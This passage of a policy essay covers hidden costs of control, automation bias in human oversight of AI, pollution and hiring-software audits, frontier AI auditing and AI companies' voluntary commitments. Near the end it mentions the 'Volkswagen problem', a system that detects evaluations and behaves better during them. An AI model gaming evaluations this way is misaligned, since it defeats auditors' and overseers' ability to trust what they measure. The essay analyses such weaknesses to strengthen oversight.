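sm > (1 − s)h

If willing agents give 40 when free and 30 when controlled, control loses 10 from each of them (h = 10). A minimum of 5 then raises the average amount given only if more than two thirds of agents are selfish, a minimum of 10 only if more than half are, and a minimum of 20 only if more than a third are. A mild control may offend honest people about as much as a strict one while getting much less out of selfish people. This is a problem for lawmakers who prefer to start with light requirements, at least where those requirements offend anyone.

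The size of h is therefore crucial, and later work suggests that the original experiment made it look larger than it usually is. In *Hidden costs of control* (2012), Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner repeated the versions with minimums of 5 and 10 four times, with 476 subjects. They largely confirmed that hidden costs exist, but found that they were usually too small to cancel the gains from control. FORRT, a network that promotes reproducible research, keeps an online atlas of replications. Its entry for the original paper, *The Hidden Costs of Control*, lists the 2012 paper as the only replication on record and its outcome as mixed.

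An experiment on an American online labour market used a task closer to ordinary work than giving points to a stranger. Each of 693 workers received a dollar for extracting information from 20 pictures, with nobody checking the results. For the next 20 pictures, the employer told some of them that they would lose their pay if they marked more than eight as unreadable. Those workers produced 5.5% less correct work than they otherwise would have. The ones who had spent the most time on the first batch reduced their output by 8.7%, while the less motivated workers hardly changed. On the hardest third of the pictures, output fell by about a fifth.

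However, the experimenters deliberately chose a control that did almost nothing to stop a lazy worker, who could mark every picture as readable and type in nonsense. They therefore measured the hidden harm of control with most of its benefit removed. In a different online experiment, control by a human employer raised performance, and tighter control did no harm. The results from the picture task are most relevant to rules that experts can satisfy with paperwork. If those rules make safety researchers less willing to do the hardest parts of their job, a regulator might receive complete forms but worse tests.

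Control can also shift effort from one part of a job to another instead of reducing it. Monitoring made students hired to identify euro coins more accurate only when the stakes were high, but it made them less punctual whatever the stakes. Lateness carried no penalty, so the students could use it to retaliate.

### What a bakery chain stopped checking

These effects could easily disappear in a real workplace, where people expect supervision. Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2024), in *Is This Really Kneaded?*, tested this at a German bakery chain with 145 stores. The chain used checklists for many things, including when bread came out of the oven and whether staff had smiled at customers. Friebel and colleagues asked employees which checklists took the most time for the least benefit, and the company dropped two of the worst in a randomly chosen half of its stores.

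Sales in those stores rose by 2.7% and fewer store managers quit. Waste and theft did not increase, and undercover shoppers gave the stores similar scores. Having more time didn't seem to explain the increase in sales, since sales rose by about as much in quiet hours as in busy ones. Surveys showed that staff trusted the company more and felt more committed to it. But more unskilled workers left once the checklists were gone, perhaps because they had relied on the structure.

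The effect differed greatly between stores. Before the experiment, regional managers predicted which of their stores would benefit. Sales rose by 5% in the stores they picked and did not change in the others. Afterwards the company abolished one of the two checklists everywhere because staff found it demeaning, but brought back the other because it helped one shift pass information to the next.

Friebel and colleagues explain the results with a formula much like the one used earlier for Hardin's argument. They add a hidden cost, θ, which includes the effort people withdraw when they feel that their employer doesn't respect them. In Hardin's case, checking is then worthwhile when

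d(1 − p)L > c + θ

The inspection in the starting example prevented $150 million of expected harm and cost $50 million, so θ would have to exceed $100 million to make it a mistake. A θ that large is possible, but the bakery experiment gives no reason to expect it. The company chose the checklists that its own staff considered nearly useless, where d was close to zero, so even a small θ made them harmful. Friebel and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in call centres, where telling workers to expect more monitoring reduced the number of suspicious calls. Some of those workers had behaved well regardless of how closely the company monitored them.

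### When a fine becomes a price

A fine can weaken people's sense of duty without making them feel distrusted. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents arrived late. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres began to charge about $3 when a parent was more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing. Late arrivals increased in the six centres with the fine, and stayed high after those centres abolished it at the end of twelve weeks.

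The usual explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned her extra time into something they could buy. Another explanation does not assume that parents became less conscientious. Before the fine, they did not know what would happen if they were often late, and some may have feared that the centre would expel their child. They learned from the small fine that the consequences were mild, and they would have remembered this after the fine was removed, which could explain why punctuality did not recover.

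The right policy depends on which explanation is correct. If fines destroy a sense of duty, a regulator should hesitate before introducing any, but if parents simply learned how little lateness would cost them, she needs a larger penalty, or at least a serious one in reserve. In an online survey, people who imagined themselves in the same situation said they would be late less often when there was a fine and went back to their old answers when it was lifted, as ordinary economics predicts. The survey found hardly any crowding out, though people may be less punctual in practice than they say they would be.

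The French town of Asnières-sur-Seine also had parents who picked up their children late from its 32 municipal leisure centres. Only about 0.6% of pick-ups were late, and they cost the town around €9,000 a year, but officials worried that other parents would start coming late too and that the staff felt insulted. The town introduced a fine in 2013. According to Deschamps and Pénin, late pick-ups fell by about 40%, from 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013.

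They attribute the difference from Haifa to how the town introduced its fine. Parents took part in the working group that designed it, and officials justified it by the burden on staff rather than the expense. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the family's income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. This resembles Braithwaite's pyramid, with a severe penalty that the authorities rarely need. The town introduced all of this at once and in every centre, so nobody can say which part worked, or whether lateness would have fallen anyway. Gneezy and Rustichini's study is stronger because it had a control group, though it lasted only a few months.

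### Checks that apply to everyone

In most of these experiments, someone chooses to control a particular person or group, and the choice reveals what the controller thinks of them. An employee who has to open his bag learns that he is a suspect if his manager searches only the employees she suspects, but he learns nothing about her opinion of him if she searches everyone. Institutionalized distrust, like the two-person rule at the bank vault, is closer to searching everyone.

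Kosfeld and Falk tested part of this argument in another version of their game, where the minimum of 10 was set by the rules rather than by the principal. Agents gave more than when a principal had chosen the same minimum. So people seem to resent the decision to control them more than the loss of freedom. This is another reason to inspect every frontier developer on a fixed schedule.

A universal rule can still discourage people by suggesting that others behave badly. If an employer starts searching everyone's bags, staff may conclude that theft is common and that they would be foolish not to steal too. Deschamps and Pénin cite experiments by Mulder and colleagues in which penalties reduced cooperation among people who had initially trusted each other highly, apparently because the penalties suggested that others were unlikely to cooperate. But parents in Asnières may have been punctual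 partly because they believed other parents were, in which case tolerating latecomers would have threatened the norm more than a rule would. A rule probably does less damage if it is introduced before people have built up trust, or after they have seen someone abuse it.

### From people to companies

None of these experiments had companies as subjects, and it isn't obvious what crowding out would mean for a company. Only its employees can feel insulted, and the experiment with the pictures suggests that those who care most about safety might react worst to a control they consider pointless. They might also react differently from the agents in the laboratory. Those agents could punish the principal by giving him less, whereas a safety researcher who tests a model carelessly because she resents the regulator mostly hurts strangers.

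The managers who decide on releases are under commercial pressure, so a company's conduct may depend less on civic virtue than an individual's does. A regulator would then have less voluntary care to crowd out. If Hume's remark about groups is true of companies, evidence from individuals will lead us to overestimate how much checking companies reduces their voluntary care.

Checks could also protect good motives from commercial pressure. Suppose a developer wants to spend three months testing a model, but expects a rival to release a similar one after three weeks. Its managers may give up on the longer tests even though they believe in them. If an inspector requires three months of testing from both companies, the careful one no longer loses customers by being careful. Deschamps and Pénin saw the same reciprocity among the parents, though with far less money at stake.

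The price effect probably carries over to companies, which employ people to calculate whether breaking a rule is worthwhile. A large developer might treat California's maximum fine as a price, much as the parents in Haifa treated the $3 fine. Detailed requirements carry another danger: a company that used to ask whether its model was safe may start to ask only whether it has run the compulsory tests, and cut any others. The minimum that legislators intended would then become the most the company does. Small experiments can make this fear plausible, but they cannot show how often it happens.

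### Can people catch a machine's mistakes?

Automation bias, the habit of deferring too readily to a machine, can lead an overseer into two kinds of mistake. A pilot may miss a fault because the warning system didn't flag it, or shut down a healthy engine because the system indicated that she should. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece from July 2026, cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55% of the time, even though they had the information they needed to catch the problem in front of them.

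Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to trust an algorithm's opinion less than a person's even after seeing that the algorithm is more accurate. An overseer can show both tendencies, for instance by approving routine results without checking them when she is tired and rejecting sound advice the day after an embarrassing mistake.

Radiologists are often the subjects of these experiments because they already work with such software. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists classified only 20% correctly, the moderately experienced 25%, and the very experienced 45%. Experience helped considerably,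 but even the very experienced radiologists misclassified more than half of these images, either by following the suggestion or through their own mistakes.

Doctors trained to evaluate AI output critically can also be misled by it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered this skill. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult a chatbot's advice. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. This group scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. The chatbot is also old by today's standards. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining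 ones may be harder to spot.

Other studies are more encouraging. For *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (2022), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands with 2,854 participants, nearly half of them civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. This suggests that people may not be especially deferential to machines, though they may still rely too much on advice in general. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga and colleagues studied American child-welfare workers who decided which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores, and the workers were less likely to follow those than correct ones. They had other information about the families, which probably helped them more than any general scepticism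 about software.

In 2022, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what such policies ask of them. Later evidence has not overturned this. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. *Human oversight of AI*, an In-Mind review for general readers, similarly reports that human involvement tends to lower accuracy on tasks that AI does better than people.

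### The arithmetic of overruling

Some of this has little to do with psychology. Suppose a system gives the right answer in a share a of cases. A reviewer corrects a share h of its errors, but also spoils a share f of its correct answers by overruling them. She improves accuracy only if

(1 − a)h > af

The table shows how small a share of the system's correct answers she can overrule before she does more harm than good, assuming she corrects half of its errors. Most of the radiologists corrected fewer than that.

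| System's accuracy | Errors per 1,000 cases | Errors she corrects | Correct answers she can afford to spoil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 100 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 100 | 50 | 5.6% |
| 99% | 10 | 5 | 0.5% |

As systems improve, a reviewer whose skill stays the same therefore goes from useful to harmful. She can still be worth having if the errors she corrects are much more serious than the ones she introduces. A doctor who overrules the software only when she wants to order another scan will cause some unnecessary scans but may save a few lives. This is a reason to give overseers a narrow task, such as looking for a particular kind of dangerous error, instead of asking them to agree or disagree with everything.

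Her skill may also decline. The World Economic Forum piece argues that people keep the expertise they need for oversight by doing the work, which the AI system now does for them. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) provides some evidence for this from Polish hospitals. It compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so other changes at the hospitals may explain part of the drop. If the effect is real, regular practice without AI would be a sensible precaution, as manual flying is for pilots.

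### Why a warning may not be enough

The EU's AI Act requires developers to help overseers remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, think this requirement is too narrow. They believe it is the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they found nothing in the Act's history to explain why it names only this one. The Act does not mention algorithm aversion, although Gaube and colleagues (2024) found that relying too little on AI did more harm in medical imaging than relying on it too much.

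Awareness also does little about many of the causes of automation bias. Psychologists treat the bias mainly as a failure of attention, which depends on tiredness, workload, the difficulty of the task, the design of the screen and whether anyone will hold the overseer responsible. A radiologist with four minutes per scan may know about automation bias and still not have time to look twice. The hospital controls her workload, but Article 14 of the AI Act places the duty to enable awareness only on the developer, who controls the screen and the instructions. Laux and Ruschemeier think a court could read a similar duty for the hospital into the Act's rules on competence and support, though those rules don't mention the bias.

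They fear that developers will try to meet the duty by just adding a paragraph to the manual. A developer that can get into trouble when overseers rely too much on its system also has a reason to go too far the other way and attach a message casting doubt on every result, so that overseers overrule the system more often. Doctors would then ignore some good advice, which would harm the hospital and its patients.

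The duty will be hard to enforce. One wrong decision cannot prove that an overseer was biased, because she might have reached it on her own, and recreating her working conditions in an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine her instructions or time stamps showing how quickly she approved each result. Sometimes there isn't even an agreed right answer. In one of their examples, software invites three of ten women and four of ten men to job interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the developer's own fairness threshold of 80%. If the overseer accepts the list anyway, she may have deferred to the machine, or she may have considered the candidates and judged the process fair.

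The Act even relies on human review to decide which systems need strict rules. Developers judge for themselves whether a system is exempt from the high-risk category, and one ground for exemption is that the system isn't meant to replace or influence a person's completed assessment without proper human review. If the reviewer in fact follows whatever the software suggests, the system could escape the oversight rules because of a safeguard that doesn't work.

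Laux and Ruschemeier would like the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI. Ideally, someone would test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, as Laux had proposed under his principle of justification, but they doubt that European officials will demand anything so expensive. Making overseers answerable for their results may be a cheaper improvement. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), which they cite, reports an experiment in which participants made fewer automation bias errors when they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Having to account for other things did not help, so a hospital that holds its radiologists to a target for speed should not expect the same benefit.

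### The comfort of a human presence

Human oversight increases public acceptance of AI more reliably than it improves accuracy. In-Mind describes strong evidence that people are more willing to accept AI when they hear that a human is involved. They assume that this person can catch mistakes, consider their circumstances, explain the result and perhaps be persuaded to change it. They also expect to be able to hold someone responsible.

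Any of these assumptions may be false. In the review's main example, a hospital has doctors approve the treatment plans of a system called DocBot. If the doctors cannot tell good plans from bad ones, their approval does not improve the plans, but patients trust the plans more. If the doctors have no authority to change a plan, patients who count on arguing with them are also mistaken. Maggetti and Busuioc's "manufactured trust" could therefore arise without anyone intending to deceive, because patients can draw the wrong conclusion even when the hospital follows the law and tells the truth about its doctors.

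The effect is a problem for the public-trust approach, because a government that judged the policy by surveys of patients would count these doctors as a success and have no reason to pay for better ones. Under institutionalized distrust, the hospital would have to show how many bad plans the doctors stop. But a doctor may also be useful in ways an accuracy test misses, such as explaining a diagnosis or listening to an objection. In-Mind criticizes the AI Act for concentrating on risk and neglecting these roles. A hospital could reasonably employ a doctor for these roles, as long as it didn't describe her as a safety check.

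### Experiments on institutions

Laboratory experiments are useful for exposing false assumptions in an institution's design. If a law depends on reviewers noticing errors, and trained reviewers miss most of them in a quiet room, the hospital should have to show that its own reviewers do better in a busy one. Experiments are less useful for predicting what the whole institution will achieve. A developer may build better software because it expects hospitals to check it, but an experiment that starts with the finished software can't measure that effect. A game that lasts an afternoon also can't show whether years of inspection would wear down a company's safety culture or create one.

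Experimenters also have to plant many errors to measure anything in an hour, while real overseers may wait weeks for one. Their attention is likely to drift, which would make them worse at catching errors than the experiments suggest, although they also know their work and face real consequences if a patient dies.

Experiments on institutions can fill some of these gaps. The bakery chain ran one when it changed its rules in half of its stores. A regulator could likewise require different review procedures in randomly chosen hospitals and compare the errors that got through. Airports have long projected images of fake weapons into luggage scans, which keeps screeners alert and lets managers measure how many they miss. A hospital that tests its radiologists on old scans could similarly slip those scans into the normal queue with deliberately wrong software results. The radiologists would know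 that some results were deliberately wrong but not which ones, and the hospital would remove the scans before anyone treated a patient because of them.

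## Field studies of auditors and self-regulating industries

The Indian state of Gujarat once tested its pollution auditors by sending a second team, unannounced, to repeat some of their measurements. Since 1996 the state has required many of its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the plant's emissions and reports to the regulator. The written rules already reflected considerable distrust of auditors, but each plant chose and paid its own. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could lose them for false reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, a form of the rotation Laux recommends.

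Regulators, auditors and plants all admitted that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile factory. Some auditors were evidently making up readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform with the regulator's help. They randomly placed about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions under new rules for two years. A lottery assigned the auditors, and a central fund paid them a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the fund tied pay to accuracy, paying 52,500 rupees per audit to the most accurate half of auditors, 40,000 to the next quarter and 35,000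 to the rest.

### What the second measurements found

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for soot and dust from their boilers. The colleges found that 59% exceeded it. For nearly three quarters of plants, auditors had reported readings just below the limit, low enough to appear legal but not so low as to look suspicious.

The table covers all the pollutants. Its last row, calculated from the other two, shows roughly what share of violations the auditors hid.

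| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to the colleges | 44% | 39% |
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Share of violations hidden | 65% | 14% |

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more truthfully where the new rules applied. The reform therefore changed auditors' incentives, not just which auditors took the work. Madison hoped a constitution would change politicians' incentives in the same way.

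Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments helped. But they were probably not enough alone, because taking real measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than inventing them, while the least accurate auditors lost at most 17,500 in pay. Fear of losing future work or a certificate probably provided the rest of the incentive.

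Pollution from the plants also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants discharged cleaner water. This estimate depends partly on a few very high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. One possible explanation is that plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

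Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. They also warn that the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors if the experiment had lasted longer. The reform did not address plants that avoided audits altogether. About 30% submitted no report in a typical year, under either set of rules.

### An industry that checked itself

In 1989 the trade association for American chemical companies, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, set up a self-regulation programme called Responsible Care. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people a few years earlier, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. Jennifer Nash compared the environmental codes of several trade associations and found that such codes appear in industries the public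 distrusts.

Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but the programme set no targets for pollution. A company could satisfy the duty to reduce waste by using less office paper. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company assessed its own progress, no outsider had to verify the result, and the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

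*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996, using data on 3,606 facilities from a federal register of toxic emissions. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business, so that a large pesticide factory would not be rated poorly just because of its size and industry.

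Members polluted more than comparable companies when the programme began. The industry as a whole then cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, but members improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, but that stricter test has little statistical power because it relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. The study found no evidence that membership reduced pollution, and only weak evidence that it made it worse.

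This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat because companies chose whether to join. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. Or they may have improved in ways the register doesn't record, such as having fewer accidents. King and Lenox also suggest that the programme may have helped by directing public pressure at companies outside it.

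They also explain why such a programme can disappoint. Fishermen who regulate themselves are protecting the fish they depend on, but the chemical companies were protecting a shared reputation. An association can improve a reputation by changing what people think, without changing what its members discharge. The government's public-trust approach has the same weakness.

The American nuclear industry's self-regulation seems to have worked better. Its Institute of Nuclear Power Operations also relied mostly on pressure from other companies, but it could go to a federal regulator with the power to close plants. Self-regulation was therefore the base of an enforcement pyramid, backed by a credible threat of closure. The institute went to the regulator twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

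In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a defender of Responsible Care replied that a new management system had replaced the codes and that a compulsory security programme now had third-party verification. King and Lenox's results can't show whether the later version worked.

### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial AI. An employer that uses software to screen applicants must hire an independent auditor every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the software. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. The law sets no minimum ratio, but American discrimination lawyers treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign.

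In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students looked for employers' audit reports and notices as a determined job-seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices among 391 employers. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, only 14 had published an audit.

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. It applies only when the software replaces human judgment or "substantially" assists it, for instance by counting for more than any other factor. Employers decide for themselves whether their software does this. Of two companies using identical software, only one might need an audit. When a report is missing, nobody outside the company can tell whether it is exempt or breaking the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance." Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23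 said the law did not apply to them.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, which looked suspiciously good. Auditors interviewed for a companion study, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues' *Auditing Work* (2024), thought that many, if not most, of the tools on the market would score below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it.

Those clients may have been acting rationally. A low ratio is useful evidence for anyone suing the employer, and a discrimination case can cost far more than the law's maximum fine of about $550,000 a year. The city also waited for complaints before acting, so the expected fine was tiny. If a law requires disclosure without protecting or rewarding it, employers will tend to disclose mostly favorable results.

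The students searched only a few months after the law took effect, and mostly looked at employers that hire Cornell graduates. More audits appeared later, and Gerchick et al. (2025) collected 44 reports covering 116 audits by November 2024. No one can calculate a compliance rate from that count without knowing how many employers the law covers.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the findings. City officials had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls about hiring software never reached the department responsible. The city accepted most of the recommendations.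 This is an example of Braithwaite's circle of guardians, although it took more than two years.

Assigning auditors by lottery, as Gujarat did, would not have fixed Local Law 144, because an employer that says it doesn't need an auditor wouldn't be assigned one. Wright and colleagues propose applying the law to any software that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer claims to use it, and putting every report in a single public register. Missing reports would then be much easier to spot.

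Access is also a problem because most employers lease their software, so neither they nor their auditors can usually examine the model or its training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules largely leave auditors to decide how to get access and what evidence to collect.

### How outsiders audit frontier developers

There are so few frontier developers that none could plausibly claim a law on frontier AI didn't apply to it. But they have more control over their auditors than New York's employers do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments use only public information and products. When a developer shares confidential material, it typically negotiates a separate contract with each assessor, and the terms are rarely public. The developer can strongly influence when the assessment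 happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes the results.

The paper's lead author, Miles Brundage, used to work on policy at OpenAI and now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that campaigns for outside audits. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), AVERI's message is that AI companies should not be allowed to grade their own homework. The Decoder reports that AVERI raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. Several of the paper's other authors work for organizations that test AI models or insure against their failures, and these organizations could gain business if audits became normal. These interests are no reason to dismiss the proposals, but an argument for distrusting auditors also applies to the people making it.

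Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best current practice. At level 2, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors would see more of the company's confidential information, rely less on its statements, and examine the whole company as well as its models. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Only at level 4 could auditors rule out serious deception by the company, so even a good audit today depends on some honesty from the developer.

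Depending on the level of the audit, the team might inspect a model's internal workings, training records, the allocation of computing power and the minutes of safety decisions, and interview staff. To protect trade secrets, a few members could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The public would get a summary, while directors and sometimes regulators would see the full report.

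Several of the proposals address auditors' incentives. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to developers. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between auditing and the industry. A new body, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

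| System | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | Plant | Plant | Regulator, in theory |
| Gujarat, new rules | Lottery | Central fund | Engineering colleges, on 20% of readings |
| Local Law 144 | Employer | Employer | City, mostly after complaints |
| Frontier developers now | Developer | Depends on a private contract | No standard arrangement |
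| Brundage and colleagues | Standard terms to prevent shopping around | Alternatives to payment by the developer, still to be explored | New oversight body |

Changing how auditors are paid is probably more urgent than accrediting them. Under Gujarat's old system, auditors were certified and rotated and could lose their certification, but they still hid about two thirds of violations. Because Duflo and colleagues tested several reforms at once, their experiment can't prove that the main fault was letting clients choose and pay their auditors. But it does show that the usual professional safeguards can fail under that arrangement.

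American policy could easily repeat the fault in Gujarat's old system if developers choose and pay the auditors that the White House has told them to hire, or the verification organizations in the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills. The government could instead collect a fee from each developer, pay auditors from a common fund and assign them itself. This would be simple to run with about five frontier developers, though there may be too few qualified auditors for a meaningful lottery. Each assignment should probably last several years, since Duflo and colleagues suggest longer terms where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business.

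Even without a legal requirement, business customers and insurers might insist on audits. They would have good reason to ask about faults that could cost them money, but less reason to pay to investigate harms to third parties.

### Measuring pollution and judging safety

The Gujarat reform depended on an agreed measure. The auditor and the college tested for the same pollutants, at the same outlet, with the same methods, and the law set a limit for each pollutant. If their readings differed widely and often, the auditor was probably at fault. AI has no such measure of safety. Two auditors can test whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon and honestly reach different answers, because one wrote better prompts, gave the model more tools or spent another month testing. Even if they agree on how often the model helps, they may disagree about what rate is acceptable.

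The more often honest auditors disagree with each other, the harder it is to catch dishonest ones. In each of the hypothetical cases below, the rate at which an auditor's findings conflict with a second team's is 25 percentage points higher for a dishonest auditor than for an honest one. The regulator acts once the number of conflicts reaches a threshold, which she sets so that she wrongly accuses only 2% or 3% of honest auditors.

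| Case | Honest auditor's conflicts | Dishonest auditor's conflicts | Findings re-checked | Threshold | Dishonest auditors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear measure | 5% | 30% | 20 | 4 | 89% |
| Disputed measure | 30% | 55% | 20 | 11 | 59% |
| Disputed measure, few re-checks | 30% | 55% | 5 | 4 | 26% |

The last case is probably closest to frontier AI, where there are few models and each re-check is expensive. Paying auditors for accuracy would also be risky there, because an auditor who expected the second team to miss a subtle danger would earn more by leaving it out of her report.

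However, much of what a developer says about safety is closer to a pollution reading. Brundage and colleagues distinguish verifying a claim from evaluating a system. It is a question of fact whether a company ran the tests it described, ran them on the model it released, and reported all the results, and a second auditor with the same records should reach the same answer. Auditors could use Gujarat's methods for these claims almost unchanged. They could establish that a company had lied about its tests even if experts still disagreed about what the tests proved.

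Audits can also go out of date sooner for AI. The colleges could usefully repeat a measurement ten days later because a factory changes slowly, but an AI developer may change its model or the surrounding software within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

Even an agreed measure is not enough. Auditors under Local Law 144 all calculated the same ratio, but employers could still keep bad results to themselves. Companies can also cheat on the measurement. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the same danger for AI evaluations as the "Volkswagen problem" in a *Lawfare* interview. An auditor who only tests the product may never discover such a trick, which is a strong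 reason to give her access to the company's records and engineers too.

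## The record of AI developers

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House that they would test their most capable models for dangers, guard them against theft and report their weaknesses. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Nobody could fine a company for breaking these promises, and the government set up no system to monitor them. The companies' record of keeping them therefore gives some idea of how developers behave when little besides conscience and reputation constrains them.

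*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had done by the end of 2024. It divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each worth one point or none. A company earned the point if its own publications showed it had done what it promised. Leaks and news reports did not count. Two researchers scored each company independently and agreed on 76% of the points, and the whole team settled the rest.

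The companies scored 53% on average for keeping their promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple, the last to sign, scored 13%.

| Promise | Companies with public proof, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Report uses for which the model is unsuitable | 15 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Test for every type of risk the commitment names | 2 |
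| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Give safety teams resources or authority | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Every company told the public what its model could do, which is also good advertising. Far fewer showed that they had kept the promises that cost money or let outsiders in. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers that anyone who stole them could use to run the model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. (The results section of the study gives 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies are consistent only with the lower figure.)

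A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no proof that a company had kept a promise. The company may still have kept it, since only one of the commitments required publication and companies have good reasons not to disclose how they protect something valuable. If companies did the work for half of the missing points but didn't publish proof, the true average would be about 77%. But the scoring was generous in places. Several companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio because they produced neither, and Meta earned a point for working with child-protection groups even though encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

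The scores also can't show whether the promises changed what the companies did. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better. King and Lenox could compare the chemical industry's promises with a federal register of emissions, but no similar register exists for AI, so Wang and colleagues had to use the companies' own accounts.

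### Promises that companies rewrote

Later assessments have been no more favorable. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, graded seven developers. Anthropic did best with a C+, and none got higher than a D for its plans to control systems that surpass humans. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose team included some of the researchers behind the White House study, gave developers an average score of 58 out of 100 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Stricter criteria may explain part of the fall.

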